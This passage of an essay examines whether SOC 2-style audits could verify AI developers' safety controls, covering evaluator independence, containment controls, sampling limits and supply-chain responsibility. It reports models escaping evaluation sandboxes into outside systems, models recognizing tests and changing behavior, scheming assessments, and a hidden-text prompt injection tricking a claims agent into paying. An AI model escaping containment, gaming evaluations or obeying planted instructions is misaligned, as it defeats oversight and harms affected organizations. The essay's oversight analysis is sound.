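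If DeepDelver's account is accurate, it is also evidence of what buyers want. Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 and added extra services when the author's company mentioned a competitor. The company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. Some of its own large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the risk assessment and the penetration test (a simulated attack) that should have supported it, and the company lost several deals because of this scrutiny.

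### What the AICPA did

The AICPA issued ethics guidance in April 2026 for accountants who work with these vendors, set out in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. The guidance lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, objectivity or compliance with the standards:

- A single vendor supplies a large share of the auditor's clients.
- The vendor sets the examination fee, or can change it without the auditor's agreement.
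- The vendor imposes a fixed deadline regardless of the client's risks.
- The auditor must pay the vendor for access to evidence.
- A non-disparagement clause stops the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

Vendors also may not advertise a guaranteed clean report on the auditor's behalf, because the auditor is responsible for marketing tied to its services. If safeguards cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level, the auditor must decline or stop the work. The guidance covers the right dangers, but it relies mostly on auditors to identify conflicts from which they profit.

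Accounting firms that do this work periodically have another firm check a selection of it, under a peer review program overseen by the AICPA's Peer Review Board. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the board sent reviewers in May 2026. The board warned that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. It said that if deadlines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, the reviewer should select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer should then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

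This is a sensible change, because a template report can look good until someone compares it with another. Reviewing five files will usually catch a firm that uses templates heavily, but may miss one that uses them for only some clients. If half of a large firm's reports come from a template, five chosen at random will include at least two template reports about 81% of the time. If only a fifth do, the figure is about 26%. Reviewers who pick the files with the shortest timelines should do better.

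A peer reviewer labels engagements "nonconforming" if they did not comply with the standards in all material respects. The firm may then receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to revise its quality system or hire an outside party to review completed work. AICPA staff planned to start identifying scheduled reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices on June 1 and to contact the reviewers early. Experts also recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

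These measures are stricter than what came before, but a milder form of the original problem remains because the reviewed firm normally selects and pays its peer reviewer. Also, state boards license accountants, not the AICPA, and Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum, a member of the working group, said that firms that ignore the standards should be reported to those boards.

The AICPA's proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria may help readers of careful reports, but they would not help much if an auditor signs conclusions that someone else wrote.

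### Who pays the people who test AI models

Outside evaluators of AI models mostly do not work as accountants do, and some refuse fees from the developers they assess, but refusing fees does not make them fully independent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it keeps control of its research methods.

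An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its models may be in a weaker position than one that depends on it for fees. An accounting firm that loses a client can usually find another, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator that loses access to one can no longer study its unreleased models.

The developers also control the timetable. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but gave it four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who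 leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

SOC rules would improve some of this, because a service auditor who cannot get enough evidence is not allowed to give a clean opinion. AI evaluators have no binding equivalent. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, called the field's transparency "quite poor overall". AEF-1 covers evaluators' conflicts of interest and working conditions, but adoption is voluntary.

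Hiring an established firm can bring back the older conflict of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That could solve much of the access problem, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by large companies. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. The AICPA's code would require an auditor to assess such a relationship before accepting the work, and to decline if no safeguard was enough.

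### Making auditors stricter

Nix proposes that accountants refuse work that compromises them and charge for the effort a real examination takes. That would protect the firms that do so, but clients could still go to less scrupulous firms, so this restraint raises the quality of the market only if readers of the reports notice who signed them. The AICPA is exploring a SOC Quality Center, whose badge would help readers do that.

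Other remedies change what the auditor stands to lose. Suppose a firm can earn an extra $500,000 a year by rushing its examinations. If caught, it pays a $745,000 fine, the same amount FTX's accountants paid, and loses a practice worth $7.5 million. With a 5% chance of getting caught each year, the expected cost is about $412,000, so rushing is still profitable. At 10%, the expected cost is about $825,000 and rushing loses money. The fine accounts for only $74,500 of that. Apart from the fine, the numbers are invented, but they suggest that detection and the loss of the practice matter much more than a fine of that size.

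An inspectorate would make misleading attestations more likely to be detected. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit companies listed in the US and can demand their working papers, and the audit firms do not choose their inspector. Its inspections do not cover SOC 2 examinations. An equivalent body for frontier AI would cover so few developers that it could inspect every engagement each year. Finding inspectors would be harder, because most people who understand dangerous-capability tests already work for the developers or the evaluators.

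A cheaper safeguard would be to require auditors to deposit every report confidentially with a regulator or the AICPA, whose staff could search them all for repeated text. Providers restrict who can read a SOC 2 report, so few people ever see two reports signed by the same firm, and the repeated text in Delve's drafts came to light only through a leak. The search would catch copied work but not an auditor who writes a fresh but shallow report for each client.

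Licensing is necessary but has a poor record as the only safeguard. The credit rating agencies had government certification, and DeepDelver says that every leaked draft already carried an audit firm's license number. A license deters bad work only if someone is willing to revoke it. That threat may not be credible for a large firm that most of the market depends on, as Scholl argues about the biggest accounting firms.

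Legal liability lets people harmed by a careless audit recover money, and it works best when the loss is moderate and easy to trace. If a payroll customer lost $2 million because an auditor ignored a broken control, a lawsuit could make the auditor pay. If an AI model that passed an audit contributed to an attack costing $10 billion, an audit firm with $20 million in assets and insurance could pay only 0.2% of the damage. Liability for harm beyond $20 million would not make the firm any more careful.

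Mandatory rotation requires a company to change auditors every few years. This limits how much an audit firm gains by keeping one client happy, and it lets a new auditor find what the previous one missed. But the company still picks the replacement, and can pick a lenient one. In the SOC 2 market, a company could rotate through several firms that all depend on the same software vendor. For frontier AI developers, there might be too few qualified auditors to rotate, and each new one would spend months learning the company's systems.

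Payment through a pool goes furthest, because the examined company no longer chooses its auditor. Developers would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and an independent body would use the money to hire the auditors. Scholl objects to a related idea from the debate over credit ratings, random assignment, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve methods of measuring AI safety. That is a good objection to random assignment, but a much weaker one to a pool that hires auditors based on the quality of their past work, since firms would then compete to satisfy the pool. The pool's managers would need enough expertise to recognize good work and enough independence from the developers to pay for it.

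Neither a pool nor an inspectorate would give an auditor more than four days with a model. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a developer has to open its records to whichever auditor is assigned from the pool, it loses most of its power to reward a friendly auditor.

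## Whether AI safety can be tested as a set of controls

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest and full access to a developer's records needs something definite to check. This is easy for payroll, where the auditor can check whether withheld tax reached the government by the due date. Supporters of extending SOC reports think AI safety can be checked the same way once someone writes the criteria. Others could object that a list of controls would miss the most important question, how dangerous the model is. Both sides can be right, because "AI safety" covers several claims and an examination can support some of them much better than others.

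### Three claims about a developer

| Claim | Example | What an examination could support |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard exists and operates | A filter checked every request to the model from January to June | The whole claim, as in an ordinary Type 2 report |
| The company follows its safety framework | The company finished every test its framework requires before each release | The claim, for commitments precise enough to test |
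| The model is acceptably safe | The model does not make a biological attack materially more likely | Some of the facts behind the claim, but probably not the claim itself |

The claim that the filter checks every request has most of the attributes of suitable criteria. Two auditors with the same logs would count the same number of unchecked requests, and readers could easily understand the result. But the criterion is incomplete, because a filter can check every request and still miss most of the dangerous ones. The auditor would need another criterion for how many dangerous requests the filter catches.

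An auditor can in principle test whether a developer follows its safety framework, but much depends on the framework's wording. The developer also wrote the framework and can revise it, which is a problem for neutrality, as it is when a SOC 1 provider writes its own control objectives.

The claim that a model is acceptably safe does worst on reliability, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and different practitioners then have to get similar results when they measure it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results are informative outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior to pass. Mallen still thinks the findings can be very meaningful. However, an accountant cannot accept an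 engagement without a reasonable expectation of getting the necessary evidence, and I doubt that anyone could honestly have that expectation for this claim.

A developer could make a safety claim testable by narrowing it, for example to "the model refuses at least 990 of these 1,000 dangerous requests". Different testers would get similar results, but attackers can make requests that are not on the list. The narrower claim is more reliable because it leaves out most of what the reader wanted to know, and it is now a claim about whether a safeguard operates.

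### Vague commitments

Safety frameworks contain many sentences that no auditor could test as written. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys a model with High capability. OpenAI said the update strengthened the requirements behind that phrase, so an auditor would have more than the phrase to work with. But deciding whether a risk is small enough would still be mostly a judgment about safety.

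Other wording makes it unclear which models are covered. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally". An auditor could not use that phrase to compile the complete list of covered models needed to test compliance.

Some commitments are almost impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked anyone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies and finds that all of them express "intentions to explore accountability mechanisms". A single meeting about such mechanisms would probably satisfy that commitment. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with commitments like these,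 and a reader who had not seen the wording would take the report as a good sign.

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing vague clauses with if-then commitments, which state a condition and the action it triggers. For example, a developer could promise that if a model scores above a set level on the biology test, two outside experts will review the safeguards before the release decision. If a commitment is still vague, they suggest the reviewer either flag it for later clarification or report that compliance cannot be determined. I would want the second option in any report that outsiders read, because giving a vague commitment a passing grade is worse than giving it no grade.

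Developers can write precise rules. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. If staff receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary and cannot determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An auditor could test this rule by comparing the times in the alert log with the times of the pauses.

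A precise rule may still be too weak, because staff could follow it and act too late. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop the activity. In one of the incidents described below, a model's action affected 15 outside systems in roughly an hour.

### Turning a framework into something testable

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a company against its framework. In the simplest, the reviewer lists the commitments as written and grades each one pass or fail, or on a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". This is cheap, and outsiders can match each grade to a sentence in the framework. But two reviewers could grade the same vague sentence differently, and the company learns little about what to fix.

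A company can instead turn the framework into a control framework, which is the method closest to SOC 2. For each commitment, the company states the outcome that would fulfil it and designs controls to produce that outcome. In one example, the objective is that the safety case (the company's documented argument that the model is safe) stays accurate after the model's release. The controls, each assessed with a yes or no, include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

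A company could make the test easy when it translates its commitments into controls. Suppose two companies' frameworks commit them to "solicit internal and external feedback" on their capability reports. One might require comments from three outside specialists and a written answer to each, while the other might only require emailing the report to a friendly professor the night before release. Both could pass every test of their controls. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the controls would fulfil the commitment, as in the design part of a SOC examination, and readers need to see the commitments and controls side by side.

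Homewood and colleagues have the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective. I think random selection is a mistake if the objective depends on one particular control. If one of five controls is broken and the reviewer tests two, the reviewer has a 60% chance of missing it. A service auditor first works out which controls are necessary to meet the objective and then tests those.

The remaining method grades the maturity of a process on a five-level scale, from reactive to optimized. The reviewer compares the result with a target, often the middle level. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company at the lowest level makes few forecasts or none. At the middle level, it describes the process fully, carries it out consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At the top level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the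 best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores.

Maturity grades suit work like forecasting or threat analysis, where a yes-or-no control would show only that someone produced a document. They are less useful for release decisions, because a company with an excellent process can still skip it once under pressure. None of the three packages that Homewood and colleagues suggest for companies uses maturity grades. The cheapest uses the text as it stands, and the other two use a light and a comprehensive control framework, respectively.

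### A worked release control

An invented developer makes nine releases in a year. Its framework says that "capability assessments are completed and approved before release" and requires four tests for each model, covering biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the risk of losing control of the model. An auditor would have to settle what "completed", "approved" and "release" mean. The result might look like this:

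- Objective: nobody outside the company can use a model until the safety committee has approved it on the basis of final results from all four tests.
- Control: the release system blocks outside access until the release record contains four final reports, the identifier of the exact version tested and the committee's approval.
- Test: the auditor compares the time of first outside access with the times of the approval and the four reports. In a copy of the release system, the auditor also asks staff to try a release with one report missing.
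- Evidence: server logs, billing records, the reports, the version identifiers and the committee's minutes.
- Exception: outside access before approval, a missing or late report, a difference between the version tested and the version released, or a missing record.

The auditor should build the list of releases from server and billing records, because the safety team's own list would leave out any release that bypassed the team.

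Nine releases with four reports each make 36 reports. Suppose the auditor finds that one cyber report became final two days after customers got access. The failure rate is 1 in 36 reports, or about 3%, but 1 in 9 releases, or 11%. The higher figure is fairer because the objective is about releases. A sample of 25 of the 36 reports would have had a 31% chance of missing the late one. With so few reports, the auditor should test them all.

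Unlike the late account removals in the payroll example, this failure has no second control to make up for it, because customers had already used the model for two days without a final cyber result. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion on this objective.

If a model scores high on the biology test and the company delays the release as its framework requires, the control has worked, so the alarming result is not an exception. A poor test is not an exception either, and that is the larger gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. A control that checks whether evaluations are complete before release would not have produced an exception. It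 would not even have applied, because the model was in use only inside the company. The developer could extend the control by counting first use by its own staff as a release, but it would still need better tests.

### A worked containment control

The same developer also promises that "models under evaluation cannot reach outside systems". No evidence could prove "cannot", because an auditor can learn only that the barriers held on the occasions examined. The promise needs rewriting as something the company does:

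- Objective: during an evaluation, the model connects only to the systems listed in the plan for that evaluation.
- Control: before each evaluation, an automated check tries to reach outside addresses from the machines the model will use, and the evaluation starts only if every attempt fails. During the run, a monitor ends the task if it sees an unlisted connection and alerts a person, who must respond within 30 minutes.
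- Test: the auditor obtains a list of all evaluations, including those that outside partners run, and compares it with records of computing use. The auditor then inspects the results of the checks, repeats some of them, and asks staff to make a harmless unlisted connection to see whether the monitor reacts.
- Evidence: evaluation plans, logs of the checks, alert records, and network logs kept by a team that does not run evaluations.
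- Exception: an evaluation that began without a passed check, any unlisted connection (even a harmless one), an alert that nobody handled in time, or an evaluation missing from the list.

Suppose the developer has 320 test environments and does 150 runs in each, for a total of 48,000. The auditor picks 60 environments at random and finds no exceptions.

If a fraction p of items are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a sample that has no faulty items. The bound is about 11% for 25 items and about 5% for 60. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

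Because 60 is a large share of 320, the exact bound is slightly lower, at 14 environments. At 150 runs each, 2,100 runs could have gone ahead without a working check, and the auditor would still have had a clean sample. Since the check leaves a log, a computer could compare all 320 environments with little extra work. That would remove the sampling uncertainty, but the check might still test for the wrong things.

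### Rare failures

| Items tested, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Auditors can accept an 11% bound for routine controls because most failures do little harm and other controls catch many of them. If a payroll processor closes 5% of accounts late, most of the delays harm nobody. The same failures also recur, so the processor can learn from them and customers can complain.

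A single failure of a dangerous-capability safeguard could be the disaster that the safeguard exists to prevent. Suppose containment fails in 1 run in 10,000. A random sample of 60 runs would include no failure 99.4% of the time, yet the developer should expect about five failures in its 48,000 runs. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Even a large sample can mislead, because the formula assumes that the sampled items resemble the ones the reader cares about. A more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped every earlier model. If all nine releases in the example had been clean, the process behind them could still have had a failure rate of 28%, so an auditor who was certain about those nine could know little about the tenth.

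A controls report is most useful for rare disasters when it covers the routine steps that make them less likely. Staff run a pre-test check thousands of times, so an auditor can use sampling to find out whether they skip it. Sampling does not show how likely a disaster is when staff do run the check.

### Report periods and release dates

A Type 2 report usually covers six to 12 months, and developers release models more often than that. Anthropic published the system card, or testing report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 15 weeks after the system card, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

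CBIZ found that reports come out an average of 70 days after the period they cover. At that pace, a report on January to June 2026 would have come out around September 8 and covered the June models but neither of the September ones. A report on all of 2026 would cover all of these models but would come out around March 11, 2027, more than five months after the release of Opus 5.5.

The delay before the report arrives is tolerable if the claim is that the company follows its release procedure. The procedure should be the same for each model, so a record of following it is some evidence that the company will do so again. A report on a particular model's safety, however, would often arrive after customers had moved on to the next model.

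The controls also change quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the environments are the settings for those tasks. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. In the weeks after the July incidents, it added a system that blocks escape attempts in real time. An auditor covering the whole year would have to test the old and new versions separately. If 25 tests are split almost evenly between two versions and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is more than 20% for each version, instead of 11% for a single version tested 25 times.

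The criteria may also change during the audit period. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. The auditor would have to judge each release by the rules in force on the day of release, and the report would have to include both versions. Otherwise a company could loosen a rule in August and get a clean opinion on conduct in May that broke the old rule.

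### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

A real case shows what a controls report might have caught. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of 141,006 evaluation runs had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew that the partner's environment had a live internet connection, and the models had been told they had none.

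The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and identified all three incidents the next day. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

A service auditor sampling these runs would almost certainly have missed the problem. A random sample of 25 of the 141,006 would have had about a 0.1% chance of including one of the six runs with the problem, and a sample of 60 would have had about a 0.3% chance. The auditor would have needed to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of including one. Anthropic's monitoring had the same weakness, because its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

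Scope would have been another obstacle. The evaluations ran on separate infrastructure without access to customer data, so a SOC 2 report on Anthropic's commercial services would probably have left them out. Even a report on safety controls might have carved out the evaluation partner, as SOC reports usually do with suppliers. It would then have listed the sealed environment as a control the partner was assumed to provide.

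The auditor would have had the best chance of finding the problem while assessing the design of the controls. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, without an adequate process for confirming that the environment was closed. An auditor might have discovered this gap without reading any transcripts, by asking how the company knew that each environment was closed. The gap would have been a finding even if no model had ever used the connection.

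This assumes that someone had made containment a control objective before the incidents, which is easy to recommend in hindsight. Anthropic's security staff had been leading a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses since early April, with about 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. By the company's account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An outside auditor working from the same list of risks could easily have missed them too. The next auditor would have a much better list, because Anthropic has since asked its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor runs in real time.

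Even if a control has the right objective, an auditor needs expertise to judge whether people operated it well. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. An auditor checking the records would see that a person had reviewed each warning, as the control required. To find the error, the auditor would have to repeat the reviewer's judgment, which requires understanding reinforcement learning.

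The OpenAI incident would have been harder to catch by checking configurations. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw, so a check before the test could have passed. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees told top executives months earlier that security was inadequate, and that the executives replied that tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time. In a SOC examination, management must disclose known control weaknesses in its letter to the auditor. Staff interviews might also have brought out the employees' concerns, although Homewood and colleagues note that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement, and suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews.

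### What safety cases add

A safety case is supposed to explain why a set of working controls is enough, which a list of those controls does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For containment, the argument might be that the barrier stops most attempts, that the monitor catches most of the rest in time, and that the two are unlikely to fail together. The auditor can test whether the barrier and the monitor worked. Specialists have to judge whether the two fail independently, and the argument shows them that this is an assumption to challenge.

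OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the deployment of models, inside or outside the company.

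Several of OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training would work as controls. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, another member of staff must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case for a training run, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case. An auditor could check for each run that the dissent came before the approval, that the team answered it, and that the run did not continue after a veto.

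OpenAI also recommends storing records of what its models did in a form that nobody can later alter, which would make an auditor's inspection much more reliable, and giving auditors enough access to verify the safety case itself. By November 18, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. Because that wording doesn't require a review, an auditor could not report a missing one as an exception.

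An accountant could therefore report on compliance, confirming that the company prepared, challenged and approved a safety case before each run. Judging whether the argument in the safety case is good requires a different kind of examiner, and OpenAI has started to bring some in. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers.

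Apollo has divided that question into four claims: that training did not encourage such behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is about past events, so complete and unaltered records could largely settle it. The one about detection is closer to a forecast, since it has to hold for attempts nobody has seen yet. Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

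## What one report could give deployers and their auditors

Apollo's conclusions, like an accountant's report on OpenAI's safety cases, would cover the developer. But a deployer buys a product, which another company may have built on the developer's model and may run on a third company's computers. Supporters of extending SOC reports can answer that each company in the chain would get its own report, as a payroll processor and its hosting provider do. Critics can reply that a model's behavior depends partly on the instructions, data and tools the other companies add, so the findings of even a thorough examination of the developer might not hold for the product.

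Whether a developer's safeguard protects a deployer's users depends on where it operates. If the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with pathogens, the model will usually refuse them no matter who hosts it. But a team that monitors for misuse protects only the traffic it can see, and a deployer's traffic may never reach it.

### An insurer's claims agent

In this invented example, an insurer receives 120,000 household claims a year and buys a claims agent from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on a frontier model that the vendor accesses through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models. The agent reads the claim form and the repair invoice, checks the policy and proposes a payment. It pays claims of up to $2,000 in full by itself. Larger claims, partial payments and refusals go to the insurer's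 adjusters.

One way to assign responsibility for such a system comes from CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS. Its rule is to divide a system into parts until exactly one party is accountable for each. The insurer's system divides roughly like this:

| Control | Developer | Cloud platform | Software vendor | Insurer |
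|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and tests it before release | Looks for abuse in the traffic | Filters what goes into and comes out of the agent | Chooses the vendor |
| Access | Protects the weights | Checks the vendor's credentials and keeps customers apart | Protects its keys and keeps its clients' data apart | Adds and removes its own staff's accounts |
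| Agent permissions | None | Offers tools for restricting access | Builds the $2,000 limit into the software | Decides on the limit |
| Logging | May hold no record of this traffic | May keep some traffic for a short time | Records each action and the model version | Keeps the claim files |
| Human review | Requires it in the usage policy | None | Makes the agent pause for a decision | Supplies qualified adjusters |
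| Response to incidents | Corrects the model | Deals with faults in the platform | Stops the agent | Corrects payments and tells claimants |

The rule of one accountable party is hard to follow for an agent like this. CoSAI classifies agents by how much they do without a person. At the level where people handle only the exceptions, it assigns accountability for the agent's behavior jointly to the application developer and the provider of the agent software. The insurer remains accountable for setting the limits.

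Logging is the row most likely to surprise the insurer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share the traffic it retains for abuse detection with the models' developers. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Some customers can obtain an exemption. A developer's monitoring team could therefore receive a clean opinion without ever seeing the insurer's claims.

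Suppose a claimant hides white text in a repair invoice telling the agent to approve the full amount, and the agent pays $1,900 for damage that never happened. CoSAI works through a similar attack, in which a customer-service chatbot exposes personal data. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for stopping the damage from spreading to other customers, the application developer for filters and limits on data access, and the deploying organization for deciding what the system could reach. CoSAI argues that several controls failed and each needs its own repair, whereas the companies usually blame each other.

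Of those controls, the insurer's own limit on each payment matters most here, by a rough estimate. If one claim in 1,000 hides an instruction, the insurer gets 120 such claims a year. If 10% of them succeed, it makes 12 bad payments and loses at most $24,000 with a $2,000 limit, or $600,000 with a $50,000 limit. A modest improvement in the model would reduce the loss far less than the lower limit does. This estimate assumes that attackers act separately. Someone who finds wording that always works could send in 500 claims and take $1 million even at the lower limit, so the insurer would also want a cap on each day's automatic payments.

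### What the reports would leave out

| Examination | What it could cover | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety report | Release tests, protection of the weights, monitoring of its own services | The platform's monitoring, and whatever the vendor and insurer do |
| Cloud platform's SOC 2 report | Infrastructure, separation of customers, incidents in the platform | The model's behavior and customers' settings |
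| Vendor's SOC 2 report | The agent's software, access to it, changes of model | The platform and the developer, probably both carved out |
| Insurer's internal audit | Payment limits, adjusters' reviews, staff accounts | All three suppliers' controls |

If the platform runs the model on its own computers, it holds a copy of the weights, so even the developer's report on protecting the weights has to include the platform's controls or carve them out.

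Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026), an opinion article, argues that assigning responsibility is not enough and that the AI supply chain needs independent attestation, as SOC reports provide in cloud computing, with audit evidence at each handoff between companies. That would help the insurer, which otherwise has only its suppliers' word. But a handoff can fail even when the companies on both sides do what their reports describe. For example, the vendor might assume that the platform's abuse detection would catch a malicious invoice, while the platform looks for breaches of the terms of use, so both controls could work as described and still miss the hidden text.

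None of the four examinations would establish whether the finished agent handles this insurer's claims properly, either. It might refuse valid claims from people who write in poor English, and the adjusters might approve its refusals without much thought. The vendor could commission tests of the agent, as AIUC-1 requires, but only the insurer can test it with its own policies, limits and staff.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner" who is accountable for the whole system and cannot delegate that accountability. The Alliance considers the five roles in its AI Controls Matrix insufficient for agents that delegate tasks, keep memories and use other organizations' tools. In this example the owner would presumably be the insurer. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot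 had contradicted the airline's actual bereavement policy. A clean report on the chatbot's supplier would not obviously have changed that result.

### Drafting the customer's controls

Developers' usage policies and deployment guides already contain most of what a list of complementary user-entity controls (CUECs) would need. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these documents as rules and advice, not as conditions of an audit opinion, so somebody would have to convert them into CUECs.

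Human review is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also binds customers who reach its models through cloud providers. If a model recommends the outcome of an insurance claim, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the claimant must be told that AI was involved. Where the law permits, the insurer can skip the review when it pays a claim in full, but not when it pays a reduced amount. The $2,000 rule in the example is consistent with this policy.

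It might not fit OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review and lists no exception for decisions that favor the claimant. The insurer would have to find out whether a $2,000 payment counts as high-stakes. If the vendor switched from one developer's model to the other's, the insurer's duties could change even if the agent did exactly the same things.

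OpenAI's *Safety checks* comes closest to a ready-made CUEC. OpenAI can block an individual end user whom the customer identifies with a code, and it tells customers that blocks work only if customers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. But OpenAI only recommends sending the codes. An auditor could not treat blocking as an effective control for customers who send no codes, so the CUEC would have to require them.

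Other candidates come from OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. A draft list for the claims agent might be:

| Draft CUEC | Who would operate it | How the insurer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified adjuster reviews each proposed refusal or reduced payment before the insurer acts on it | Insurer | Compare the times of reviews and decisions in the claim files |
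| Claimants learn that AI contributed to the decision | Insurer | Read a sample of decision letters |
| The agent can reach only the data and actions it needs | Vendor, within limits the insurer sets | Ask it to pay $2,001 or open an unrelated file |
| The customer tests its application against hidden instructions | Vendor | Submit harmless invoices with hidden text |
| Each end user has a stable code, and blocked users cannot open new accounts | Vendor | Try to replace a blocked test account |
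| After the developer's monitoring halts the agent, staff stop further actions, keep the records and check what the agent has already done | Vendor and insurer | Run a drill with a simulated halt |
| The customer promptly revokes exposed access keys | Vendor | Read the tests in the vendor's SOC 2 report |

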